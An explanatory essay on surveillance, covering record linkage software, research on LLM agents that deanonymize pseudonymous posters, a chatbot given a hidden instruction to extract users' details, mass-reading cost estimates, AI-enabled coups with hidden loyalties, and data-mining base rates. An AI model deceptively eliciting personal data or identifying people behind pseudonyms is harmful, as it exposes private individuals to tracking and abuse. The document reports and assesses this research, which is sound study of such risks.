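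An investigator could match license plate sightings to phones in the same way. Suppose a region has a million phones, and one in 10,000 is near a given camera at any moment. If Joan's phone always reports its position, the odds would be about 100 to 1 that a phone near her car at two independent sightings is hers. But if both sightings were on her usual drive to work, her neighbors' phones may have passed at the same times. The investigator would learn much more from a sighting on an unusual trip.

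Phones that repeatedly move together can also reveal relationships. *Group Colocation Behavior in Technological Social Networks* describes a study of the photo-sharing service Flickr in which Crandall and colleagues found that being in the same place at the same time on even a few occasions strongly predicted a social tie.

How much a coincidence proves depends on how it is defined. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* reports that Meta, which owns Facebook, counts one when two users spend at least five minutes in the same square, about 600 meters wide. Hundreds of strangers may be in such a square, so one coincidence proves very little about two people. Meta gives researchers only average rates for whole areas. The case for a relationship is much stronger if Joan's phone and her sister's travel from the same house to the same hospital every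 third Tuesday. Two phones that are never apart may belong to one person.

### People as linked objects

Investigators need to store these connections so they don't have to find them again. Palantir, a US company, sells software for this to police forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. Palantir's *Back-End Application Overview*, a help page from a sheriff's office, explains the design. An object represents a person, a thing, a document or an event. Its properties are details such as a birth date or eye color, and a link describes how two objects are connected.

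Joan would be one object and her car another, joined by an ownership link. Each plate sighting would be an event linked to the car. An officer who starts with a sighting near the hospital can then follow the links to the car, to Joan and to her sister. IBM describes a similar design for i2 Analyze, another program for investigators.

Police can also merge records by hand. Vice's *Revealed* describes a manual for Palantir's Gotham software that the outlet obtained through a public records request. Palantir's instructions start with a search for a name in the records of the Los Angeles police and sheriff's departments. A chart then shows how many of the results share the same value for each property. Palantir advises officers to look first for unique numbers, such as a Social Security number, and to read the details before merging records. The officer then selects the records and clicks "Resolve",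 which combines them into one. These steps do not include calculating the odds that the records belong to the same person.

Suppose an officer merges Joan's record with that of another Joan Cook, who was once arrested for fraud. Gotham lets analysts work in separate versions of the data, so at first the mistake may affect only one investigation. If the officer publishes the merged record to the shared database, a colleague who searches for Joan's license plate can find the fraud arrest. Another colleague who looks for the fraud suspect's associates can find Joan's sister. If everyone in the database has links to ten people, the merge gives Joan ten false associates, and their links could lead to as many as a hundred more people.

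The error can also grow, because the merged record now has two addresses and two phone numbers, so new records about either woman will seem to fit it. Palantir sets permissions separately for each data source, which can hide conflicting details. An officer might see the arrest but not the birth date that shows it belongs to someone else.

Palantir's software can undo a merge. The company's *Object resolution basics* explains that the original records keep their separate histories, and that details added after the merge can later be assigned to the right person. But someone first has to notice that the merge was wrong, and separating the records does not correct reports officers have already printed or spreadsheets they have sent to another agency.

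## What can AI do with this data that older software could not?

Software such as Splink compares records using fields such as surname and ZIP code. Suppose Joan also posts on a gardening forum under the name mossyboots. Over five years she mentions a late frost, a closed bridge that doubled her drive to work, a sister who lives nearby and a job in an insurance office. Those details might narrow the author down to a handful of people, but they are scattered through hundreds of messages rather than stored in fields that software can compare. Before LLMs, somebody had to read the messages or write a separate program to look for each kind of detail.

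### Film ratings

The best-known attack of the older kind used data already in columns. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way to recommend films. It removed the subscribers' names but left the film, rating and date.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could find the rest. Their program scored every record by how well it fit the known ratings, and gave obscure films more weight. A film rated by n subscribers had a weight of 1/log n, so one with 100 ratings counted 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The program reported a match only if the best score beat the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

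Eight ratings were enough to single out 99 percent of the Netflix records, even if two were completely wrong and the dates were up to two weeks off. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68 percent. The researchers also compared the Netflix data with ratings people had posted on the Internet Movie Database, a public website. They found some of those people's Netflix records, which suggested political views that their public ratings had not shown.

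*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack with AI agents given only general instructions in plain language. It used groups of 1,000 Netflix subscribers and deliberately distorted the known ratings and dates. With eight known ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the 2008 method both found the right record about 99 percent of the time. With two, the success rate was 79 percent for GPT-5, 56 to 60 percent for the older method, and 53 percent for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. On data already organized in tables, AI improves accuracy only when the attacker knows little, and not with every model. But it spares the attacker the work of designing a matching program.

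### From writing to attributes

AI makes a much bigger difference when the data is ordinary writing. Staab, Vero and colleagues (*Beyond Memorization*, 2023) gave nine LLMs 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and asked them to guess eight attributes of each user, including age, sex, income and location. The first guesses of GPT-4, the most accurate model, matched the researchers' labels 85.5 percent of the time. The figure was 97.8 percent for sex and 62.5 percent for income.

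In one of the paper's examples, a commuter complains about waiting to make a hook turn. GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that unusual maneuver. The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes place names, dates, ages and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 percent to about 55 percent, but no further, because slang and mentions of local habits remained.

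These figures measure agreement with the researchers, who had inferred the labels from the same comments, sometimes with a web search. If the researchers and the model misread a joke in the same way, the model's answer would count as correct. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, and dropped the labels they were unsure of. The result shows that GPT-4 could infer most of what a careful reader could, but it doesn't show how much an average comment reveals. Labeling took the researchers about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile, and they estimate that an LLM is 240 times as fast.

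An LLM can also use conversation to draw out personal information missing from the data. Staab and colleagues set up a friendly chatbot with a hidden instruction to learn the user's age, sex and location. Because testing it on real people would have been unethical, they had other copies of GPT-4 play the users and told them not to reveal those facts. The chatbot still guessed correctly 59 percent of the time. Real people might be more or less guarded than the simulated users.

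### Matching accounts in four stages

Inferring a person's attributes does not by itself identify them. Lermen and colleagues combined this kind of inference with a search for the person, in four stages they call Extract, Search, Reason and Calibrate. In their main test, they started with LinkedIn profiles, where people publish their careers under their own names, and tried to find each person's account on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

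In the Extract stage, an LLM reads everything an account has posted and summarizes what it reveals about the author. In the Search stage, another model converts each summary into a set of numbers, much as face recognition software does with faces. The system then picks the 100 accounts whose numbers are closest to the LinkedIn profile's. This does the same job as blocking in older software.

In the Reason stage, an LLM compares the 100 summaries with the profile and either picks one or gives no answer. A more expensive model then checks the choice. In the Calibrate stage, the system gives each match a confidence score and discards matches that score below a cutoff.

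The researchers tried this on 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the cutoff set for 99 percent precision, the system found the right account for 45.1 percent of the profiles, or about 445 people. A version of the Netflix method found 0.1 percent, or one person. The Search stage alone found 4.4 percent, so most of the improvement came from having an LLM read and compare the shortlisted accounts.

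The older method was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had to work from a list of 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and much of what people write fits none of them. A program built specially for this task might have done better than 0.1 percent. The 45.1 percent figure is also not very stable, since another run in the same paper, with the same number of accounts and the same precision, produced 33.0 percent.

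### Larger crowds and fewer clues

Finding someone gets harder as the number of candidates grows. At 90 percent precision, the system found 68.3 percent of people among 1,000 accounts and 55.2 percent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues fitted a line to their results:

recall (in percent) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of accounts)

Each tenfold increase in the number of accounts lowers the result by about nine percentage points. For 100 million accounts, the formula gives 27 percent, but that pool is more than 1,000 times as large as any they tested, and the trend may not hold at that size.

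The kind of writing affects the results more than the number of candidate accounts does. In a harder test, the researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films both in the site's main film forum and in smaller ones. They treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts and tried to match them through the films mentioned. At 99 percent precision, the system matched 2.8 percent of the users and the older method matched none. Nearly half of these users mentioned just one film in both places. Among those who mentioned ten or more, the system matched 17 percent.

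A third test split the histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and hid the later parts among 10,000 candidates. This time the system could use everything people had written, and it matched about a third of them at 99 percent precision. A person who abandons one account and opens another may still be recognizable because they mention the same job, town and hobbies. But two halves of one account are probably more alike than two accounts that someone has tried to keep separate.

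### Agents that search the web

The four-stage system needs a list of candidates, but an agent can look for them on the open web. Lermen and colleagues gave an agent the profiles of 338 Hacker News users, with names, personal links and account handles removed. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67 percent, and gave the wrong name for 25, so 90 percent of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On Reddit, the agent named 13 of 25 academics but only 9 of 36 people who had posted in a forum about software careers, where many comments were too general to identify anyone.

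The main weakness of these tests is that their subjects had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities. The researchers needed those links to check the answers, but people who post them have little reason to hide anything else. The edited profiles also kept employers, universities, local businesses and colleagues' names, which a more careful person might never mention. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their agent would probably identify fewer people among ordinary pseudonymous accounts.

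However, they argue that wrong guesses should not become more common, because a well-calibrated system gives no answer when it has too little evidence. That is plausible, but they did not test it on accounts whose owners were trying to hide. Precision also depends on how many of the people searched for can be found at all.

Agents can also identify people from their search histories. In 2006 the internet company AOL published its users' searches without their names. Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or unusual interests, and excluded any in which people had searched for themselves. For 10 of the 40, an agent proposed a name that the researchers could support with public evidence. The researchers had picked promising cases, so this doesn't show that a quarter of all AOL users could be identified. But identifying the person behind a history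 also reveals who made every search in it, including any about an illness, a debt or a divorce.

### Redacted interviews

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which professionals, 125 of them scientists, told a chatbot how they used AI at work. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. These transcripts are a more realistic test than the Hacker News accounts, because the interviewees had not attached their names.

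In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used an LLM to find 24 scientists who had discussed published work. An agent then searched the web for papers or theses that fit their descriptions and rated its confidence in each match. Li read the seven strongest matches and accepted six. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. A thesis identifies the scientist because it has one author, but a paper with several authors may only narrow the list of candidates. In several cases, the scientists revealed the details that identified their project when they answered the chatbot's follow-up questions.

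Other researchers then tried the same interviews, including Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, who used newer models and covered all the professions.

| Study | Interviews searched | Matches accepted | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 that mentioned published work | 6 | Compared the transcripts with the publications |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 that discussed past research | 9 | Judged by hand and rejected 2 others |
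| Ko and colleagues | Scientists' interviews | 6 | Looked for public evidence that fit several clues |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | Required the same name in at least three of four runs |

None of these researchers had a list of the participants, so all the counts are judgments. Ko and colleagues could not tell whether their six were the same people as Li's. Wen and Li's check is the most systematic, but it measures consistency, and a model could make the same mistake four times. Checking still matters, because 60 of the 124 confident answers from their first pass pointed to Anthropic's dataset itself instead of a person.

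The interviews included criticism of colleagues and doubts about the speakers' own skills. Li reported the problem to Anthropic, which replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the chatbot had told the general workforce group, 1,000 of the 1,250 participants, that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them.

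### Results with newer models

Wen and Li wanted a test with known answers, so they started with 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum for question-and-answer sessions and linked to web pages about themselves. An LLM used those pages to write an imaginary interview with each person about AI at work. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, then tested whether 15 combinations of models and settings could identify the subjects.

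The five best named 47.0 to 48.3 percent correctly. They included GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI released in July 2026, and two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately, so its developer cannot watch for misuse. The models' confidence ratings also helped show which names were likely to be correct. Of all the names the six strongest combinations suggested, 18 to 45 percent were correct, compared with 89 to 97 percent of those they marked as high confidence.

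With search turned off, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash still named 15 to 28 percent of the people from what they had learned in training, and taking down a web page would not prevent that. With search on, the difficult part was finding the right page. Once the person's name appeared in the search results, the models gave the correct answer 91 percent of the time.

Wen and Li's 48 percent figure does not apply to the general public, because their subjects had chosen publicity and many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders. The models named professors far more often than actors, probably because a university, a research field and a list of publications together identify one person, while a whole cast shares the same film credit. The 43 accepted matches are 3.4 percent of the 1,250 real interviews. That rate may be closer to what an attacker could expect with ordinary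 professionals, although the matches are unconfirmed.

This test suggests rapid progress, although it was new and so can't show how newer models would do on Lermen's Hacker News accounts. On 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, named 42 percent of the subjects, and GPT-5.6 Terra named 95 percent at its highest setting. But GPT-4.1 Mini was a small, cheap model even when it was new, so only part of the difference is due to the 15 months between them.

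### Locating photographs

Models that accept images can also infer where someone took a photograph. Some picture files contain the camera's coordinates, which older software can read, but many websites delete the coordinates from uploaded pictures. A model can still use clues in the scene, such as the language on a sign, the side of the road people drive on, the shape of the utility poles, and the plants.

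In *PIGEON* (2023), Haas, Skreta and colleagues trained a model on scenes from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street-level image was taken. More than 40 percent of the model's guesses were within 25 kilometers of the right place, and it won all six of its matches against one of the world's best players. That model could only locate images, but in April 2025 users of OpenAI's general-purpose o3 model began posting examples of it locating their own snapshots, though people are more likely to post successes than failures.

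A location guess accurate to within 25 kilometers leaves an area of almost 2,000 square kilometers, which is too large to identify a house. But it can supply the town or county missing from someone's written posts. If Joan posts a picture of her dahlias with a water tower behind them, an agent could estimate a rough location from the picture, then search that area for towns with both a water tower and the closed bridge she complained about.

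### Open-ended questions

Investigators often have questions broader than who owns an account, such as which cars seen near two burglaries belong to people who know each other. With older software, an analyst has to know which tables contain the answer and which fields connect them, then write a query. An LLM can take the question in ordinary words, write the query, and read the case notes and messages that the query can't interpret. Flock's video search tool does a small part of this.

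Ko and colleagues tested a simple form of such questioning with invented data. They gave models two tables of ten records each, one of them without identities, with exactly one person in both. They asked ordinary business questions, such as whether customers who wrote more reviews also spent more. Although nobody asked the models to identify anyone, Claude 4.5 picked out the shared person in 46 of 60 cases, OpenAI's o4-mini in 24 and GPT-5 in 8. When the researchers asked directly for someone who appeared in both tables, Claude 4.5 succeeded in 55 cases and GPT-5 in 51.

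Ten records is a small sample, and the tables contained no near-doubles like the two William Smiths. Fellegi and Sunter's method might also have found the shared person if someone had specified which fields to compare. But the models identified the relevant fields themselves, and some made the connection without being asked. An analyst who asks a harmless question about spending could therefore receive a customer's identity along with the answer. The test does not show how often such links would be wrong in a police database with millions of people and several kinds of records.

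### Skill or cost?

Lermen and colleagues write that their models use the same clues a skilled investigator would recognize, and that the gain is lower cost. The other studies mostly agree: Staab's researchers inferred the same attributes by reading, and Li could confirm matches by comparing a transcript with a paper. Lermen's claim that the agent does in minutes what could take a person hours is an estimate, however, because the study did not directly compare the two.

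The models do have one advantage over any single expert, which is that they know about more subjects. A person who recognizes a Melbourne traffic rule is unlikely to also recognize an obscure laboratory technique. In Staab's test, GPT-4 did better on attributes that the human labelers had used a search engine to identify than on some that required only careful reasoning. A team of specialists with enough time could probably match the model.

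Finding enough investigator time is harder. In the LinkedIn test, the system shortlisted 100 accounts for each of 987 people, or 98,700 comparisons in total. At five minutes per comparison, the work would take one investigator about four years full-time. A police force might spend that long on a murder inquiry, but it is unlikely to do so to find the forum accounts of 987 people it had no reason to suspect.

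## How much cheaper does AI make watching a whole population?

The LinkedIn test covered only 987 people. A government that wanted to watch a country of 300 million used to need enough staff to look at everything it collected, and hardly any governments could afford that many.

### Collection outran reading

In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar Technologies, an American satellite company, told the think tank CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up would have taken about 31,000 analysts. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* repeats the estimate and adds that American drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage.

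Analysts also lost time fetching data from systems that did not connect. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for bringing AI to its forces. He recalled that analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. His figures are approximate, and he was describing the problem he was appointed to fix, but they suggest that hiring more analysts would not have helped much.

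Banks and other firms send about 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year to FinCEN, a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN reads almost none of them, according to *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems. But immigration agents search the database about a million times a year. An official was therefore unlikely to come across a person named in a report without searching for the name. If each report is 2,000 tokens long (a token averages about three-quarters of an English word), a cheap LLM could now read a year's worth for about $800.

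### Following one person

In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, Bankston and Soltani (2014) estimated what federal agents would spend to follow one suspect by different means. They based their figures on *United States v. Jones*, a Supreme Court case about a GPS device that police hid on a man's car for 28 days.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, with one agent in each | $275 | $184,800 |
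| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device attached to the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the cheapest phone company | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper saved less than the GPS device because two agents still had to follow the car. With GPS, agents worked only to attach and remove the device, which took four hours of paid time. Tracking a car for a single day therefore cost $10 an hour, and the hourly cost fell the longer the device stayed on.

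Bankston and Soltani left out the price of equipment and the cost of reviewing the data. Agents who tail a car see where the driver goes and often what he does there, while a GPS device produces coordinates that somebody has to interpret. That interpretation was a small extra when following a suspect cost $275 an hour, but it is most of the expense when tracking costs four cents an hour, and AI makes it cheaper.

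Justice Alito wrote in the Jones case that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". A few years earlier, Judge Richard Posner had imagined a government hiring another 10 million police officers to tail every vehicle in the country, and doubted that judges should treat mass GPS tracking as just a more efficient way to do this. Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts presume a violation of privacy whenever a new technique is at least ten times cheaper than the one before it, though they admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2023), in *Search and Seizure Budgets*, would instead cap the number of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period, which would restore by law a limit that the cost of paying officers used to impose.

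### Reading everything that people write

Suppose an agency had a copy of everything that 300 million people write, and that each of them writes 5,000 words a day, though many people write far less. At 250 words a minute, one person's daily output takes 20 minutes to read, and the whole country's takes 100 million hours. The agency would need 12.5 million readers on eight-hour shifts, more than Posner's police officers. At $15 an hour, their wages would be about $550 billion a year.

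AI companies charge by the token, and 5,000 words are about 6,700 tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, the yearly cost of having a model read everything once is:

300,000,000 people × 6,700 tokens × 365 days × $0.10 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $73 million

Ten cents is what OpenAI charges for text given to GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-6 models on its price list.

| Reader | Price | One reading of everything, per year | Saving over human readers |
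|---|---|---|---|
| People | $15 an hour | $550 billion | |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 per million tokens | $7.3 billion | 75 times cheaper |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 per million tokens | $1.5 billion | 370 times cheaper |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 per million tokens | $73 million | 7,500 times cheaper |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a half-price rate for work that does not need an immediate answer, which could lower the Luna figure to $37 million. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, which appears to be a newer price list, lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $4, apparently at the half-price rate. A reading by that model would then cost $2.9 billion. Google Cloud offers Gemini 3.7 Flash at a promotional $0.375 for similar non-urgent work, which would make a reading cost about $275 million.

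These prices change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by about 80 percent, to $0.20 per million input tokens. Before the cut, the same yearly reading would have cost around $730 million with that model. Some of the cut may reflect competition more than cheaper computing, because cheap Chinese open-weight models were pressuring OpenAI and Anthropic. A government would probably not send its intercepts to a company's public service. It could run an open-weight model on its own machines, where the cost would depend on chips, electricity and how heavily it used the machines.

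### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate assumes that the agency already has the text, and getting it could be the hardest part. People's writing is spread across many companies, and some of it is in encrypted messages that the companies cannot read. Storing the text would cost comparatively little, because the whole country writes about 9 terabytes a day, which fits on one large hard disk.

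OpenAI charges five times as much for the text its GPT-6 models write as for the text they read. A 100-word summary of each person's day would add about $7 million a year with Luna. If the model first wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each person, that would add another $55 million.

Rereading old messages costs more, but a model that reads only today's messages will not detect that Joan has stopped mentioning work or started writing to someone new. If it reread the past 30 days of messages every day, the Luna bill would rise from $73 million to $2.2 billion. The agency would still need a shortcut such as blocking to compare people with one another. Identifying the person behind an anonymous account is a separate task, which cost $1 to $4 per attempt in the test by Lermen and colleagues.

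Speech has to be recorded and transcribed before a model can read it as text. The Complex Systems episode puts the cost of transcribing every podcast ever made at approximately nothing, but podcasters use good microphones and publish their recordings. A conversation in Joan's kitchen can't be transcribed unless a device records it.

Video is much more expensive. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, estimated in March 2026 that there are 100 million surveillance cameras in America. If a model looked at one frame from each camera every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens a frame and $0.10 per million tokens, the bill would be about $30 billion a year. The number of cameras is uncertain, though. *I want the deal that the US government got*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a court brief that gives about 70 million for 2018, which would lower the bill to $22 billion. Patel expects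 the cost to fall tenfold each year, to $300 million after two years. The recent price cuts make that plausible for a while, but it is an extrapolation. One frame every ten seconds would also miss many people who walk past a doorway camera.

### Cheap reading and good judgment

The figures so far are the cost of running text through a model, whether or not it interprets the text correctly. Suppose Joan texts her sister that she could strangle the mayor over the closed bridge. A cheap model might flag the message as a threat. A better model, or a person who had read her earlier complaints, would interpret it as annoyance about her drive to work.

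An agency could use Luna to screen every message and send the most suspicious 1 percent to Astra. That would cost about $147 million a year, a fiftieth of the cost of using Astra for every message. But Astra would not check any suspicious messages that Luna missed.

Someone must then decide what to do about the people the system flags. If it flags one person in 1,000 each day in a population of 300 million, that is 300,000 people. At ten minutes each, checking them would take 6,250 employees working eight-hour shifts every day. An agency with only 500 would have to ignore 92 percent of the flags or spend 48 seconds on each. Using AI to read the data therefore moves the staff shortage from the initial reading to the final decision, where mistakes do the most harm.

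CSIS writes that Maven's software can speed up military targeting without losing rigor, because human analysts still check the AI's labels. Its evidence covers speed and staffing, including an exercise in which about 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000, but it gives no error rates.

### Staff who can refuse

If a government employed 12.5 million readers, any of them could refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that most people have limits on what they will do, but AI does not. He also worries that democratic governments could get around the safeguards that stop them from using their intelligence services against their own citizens, because AI tools need so few operators.

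Amodei thinks a government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the US Constitution. Such recordings used to be of little use because nobody could sort through them, but AI could use them to work out what most citizens think and whom they support. Part of his argument concerns AI more powerful than today's. He has a stake in the question, since Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance.

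Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar make a broader version of the argument in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). People who seize power illegally have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some attempts have failed because they refused. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could seize power without their help. The paper describes three dangers: leaders could deploy AI systems that are loyal to them personally, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust, or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. One job such a group would need done is watching for opponents inside the government.

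The historical evidence that staff act as a check on surveillance is mixed. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and two years later Congress ended the program. In 2018 Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, but Palantir took over and the project grew. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 people, and for decades their numbers made the surveillance worse. A state that chooses its staff for loyalty and punishes dissent can employ many people and still have few who refuse orders.

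Automated surveillance also still depends on some people. Phone companies and city officials control much of the data, and they can refuse to share it, as Mountain View did when it shut down its cameras. But a government can buy some of that data from a broker whose employees never learn what it is for. Engineers have to keep the system running, and although there may be only a few dozen of them, one can reveal a great deal, as Snowden did.

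Arrests need many more people. If two officers spend four hours on each arrest, detaining the 300,000 people flagged in a single day would take 300,000 officers a full eight-hour shift. Those officers could still refuse, but each might see only a name and an order, with no way to tell that the list came from private messages. Some punishments need no officers, because a government can stop a benefit payment or deny a passport by changing an entry in a database.

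Leaders who replace their staff with AI have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that these leaders would have few people left to help control it, so an AI system with its own aims could take power more easily. This risk might persuade a cautious leader to keep human staff, but it makes a reckless leader who replaces them anyway more dangerous.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios in *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the department already has enough AI policy to avoid a regulatory vacuum. But policy restrains an agency only if somebody notices violations, and the agency's staff are often best placed to do so.

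Software can do some of that work by recording every search, who made it and the reason they gave. Such a log is more complete than an employee's memory, and AI makes it cheap to review. Luna could read a million search entries of 100 tokens each for $10. But the review is useful only if the people whose searches are logged cannot tamper with the log, and if the reviewer can check their reasons. An officer who looks up his former wife can enter "burglary inquiry" as the reason, and a model that reads only the log cannot detect that there was no burglary.

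## How often are such systems wrong, and does more data help?

How often a system is wrong depends on the task. A detective who wants Joan's address is looking up a known person. The record may be out of date, but that mistake affects only Joan and perhaps whoever lives in her old house. If he wants to know whether Joan is the gardener who posts as "mossyboots", he is linking records, and the more people resemble her, the more likely he is to pick the wrong person. If he wants to know who in the country will attack a mayor, he is predicting conduct. No record contains the answer because the attack hasn't happened, so he has to search for people who resemble past attackers.

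### Searching everyone for a few terrorists

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies considered searching records of the whole population for signs of terrorism. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) argued that this would fail. Jonas was an IBM engineer who built software for joining records, so he had no general objection to data analysis.

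A hypothetical medical test illustrates the problem. The test is right 99 percent of the time, and one person in 1,000 has the disease it detects. If all 300 million Americans took it, the test would find 297,000 of the 300,000 sick people. It would also send nearly 3 million healthy people for a biopsy, so only about 9 percent of the positive results would be correct.

Terrorists are much rarer. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, a reply to Jonas and Harper, Taipale (2007) assumed that there were 3,000 in the country, or one person in 100,000. This share is the base rate, or how common the target is in the population searched. A test that correctly classifies 99 percent of both terrorists and innocent people would flag 2,970 terrorists and about 3 million innocent people, so about 0.1 percent of its flags would be correct.

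A second check can help a great deal. Suppose it again flags 90 percent of the terrorists and 1 percent of the innocent people whom the first test flagged. The share of correct flags rises to about 8 percent, and a third check with the same error rates would raise it to 89 percent. But this works only if the checks' errors are independent. Suppose a tenth of the innocent people were flagged because of an error in their records, and the second check uses the same records and flags them all again. Then less than 1 percent of the flags remaining after the second check are correct.

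| Checks applied | Terrorists still flagged | Innocent people still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 2,970 | 3 million | 0.1% |
| First test and an independent second check | 2,673 | 30,000 | 8% |
| First test and two independent checks | 2,406 | 300 | 89% |
| First test and a second check that repeats a tenth of its false alarms | 2,673 | 327,000 | 0.8% |

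Jonas and Harper also doubted that anyone could build a test that was right 99 percent of the time. Credit card companies can learn what fraud looks like from thousands of known cases a year, but major terrorist attacks happen once every few years, and each one is different. Marketers mine data for likely customers, and more than 90 percent of the people they pick don't respond, but each wrong pick wastes only postage and a moment of someone's time.

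Jonas and Harper's main example of failure was a list that Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, made just after September 11. He searched his company's records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion, and eventually named 1,200 people as the biggest threats. Five of them were hijackers. Jonas and Harper pointed out that more than 99 percent of the list was wrong, even though Asher made it when the hijackers and their methods were already known.

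The list can also be read as a success. A random selection of 1,200 Americans would almost certainly have included none of the 19 hijackers. Asher's list was tens of thousands of times better than that, and it was short enough for an agency to investigate everyone on it. But nobody knows how well Asher would have done on September 10, when a list could still have helped prevent the attacks.

Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start with known suspects instead. By late August 2001, the FBI was looking for two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Both had used their real names to get California driver's licenses, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego phone book. A private investigator could have found them with an ordinary records search. Their shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards could have led to others in the plot. The FBI treated the search for al-Mihdhar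 as routine and assigned it to one agent, with 30 days to open a case.

### The case for several stages

Taipale accepted the arithmetic but thought it described a system nobody would build. A real system would begin with a group in which terrorists were more common than in the general population. It would apply a cheap test, then use more expensive and intrusive ones only on the people who remained. It might later find people it had missed through their links to people it had found. He also argued that software could learn to recognize preparations that happen more often than attacks, such as identity theft and weapons purchases.

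In one of his examples, a program lists all the frequent flyer accounts that more than one person uses. Most are harmless, so the program then keeps only the accounts in which one user has a connection to terrorism, such as a phone number that known suspects have used. This method would probably produce far fewer false alarms than a search for suspicious behavior, but mainly because it relies on a list of suspects. That makes it close to what Jonas and Harper recommended.

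The disagreement is sharper when there is no suspect to start from. Taipale cited simulations in which several stages removed most false alarms and missed almost nobody, but he said real systems needed more research. Senator Patrick Leahy, the committee's chairman, asked in writing what evidence there was that data mining had prevented attacks. Harper (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, replied that secrecy made it hard to tell which programs used data mining, let alone whether they worked.

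### SKYNET

NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of National Security Agency slides later leaked by Snowden, describes one such program, a search for al-Qaeda couriers among about 55 million phones in Pakistan. The agency had identified seven phones it believed couriers used. It measured 80 features of how people used and traveled with their phones, then trained software to tell the couriers' phones from 100,000 others chosen at random. To test the software, analysts left one courier's phone at a time out of the training and checked whether the software could find it.

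When the analysts set the cutoff so that the software found half the couriers' phones, it also flagged 0.18 percent of the others. Across the country that would be about 99,000 phones, and Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* gives the same figure. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent. That is far better than a 99 percent test, but the software would still flag 4,400 innocent people's phones. If Pakistan had 100 couriers, the software would find 50 of them, and about 1 percent of its flags would be correct.

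Even these rates are uncertain. The detection rate of about half came from only seven phones, so detecting one more or one fewer would change it by 14 percentage points. The statistician Patrick Ball called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic", according to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. For the extra training examples, the analysts kept only phones with "interesting" travel patterns, which could have taught the software to find anyone who travels a lot.

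The agency was more encouraged by the 500 phones with the highest scores. It was already monitoring 21 of them, while a random sample of 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The software was clearly better than chance at picking out monitored phones, but the slides do not show whether the 21 belonged to couriers or who was using the other 479.

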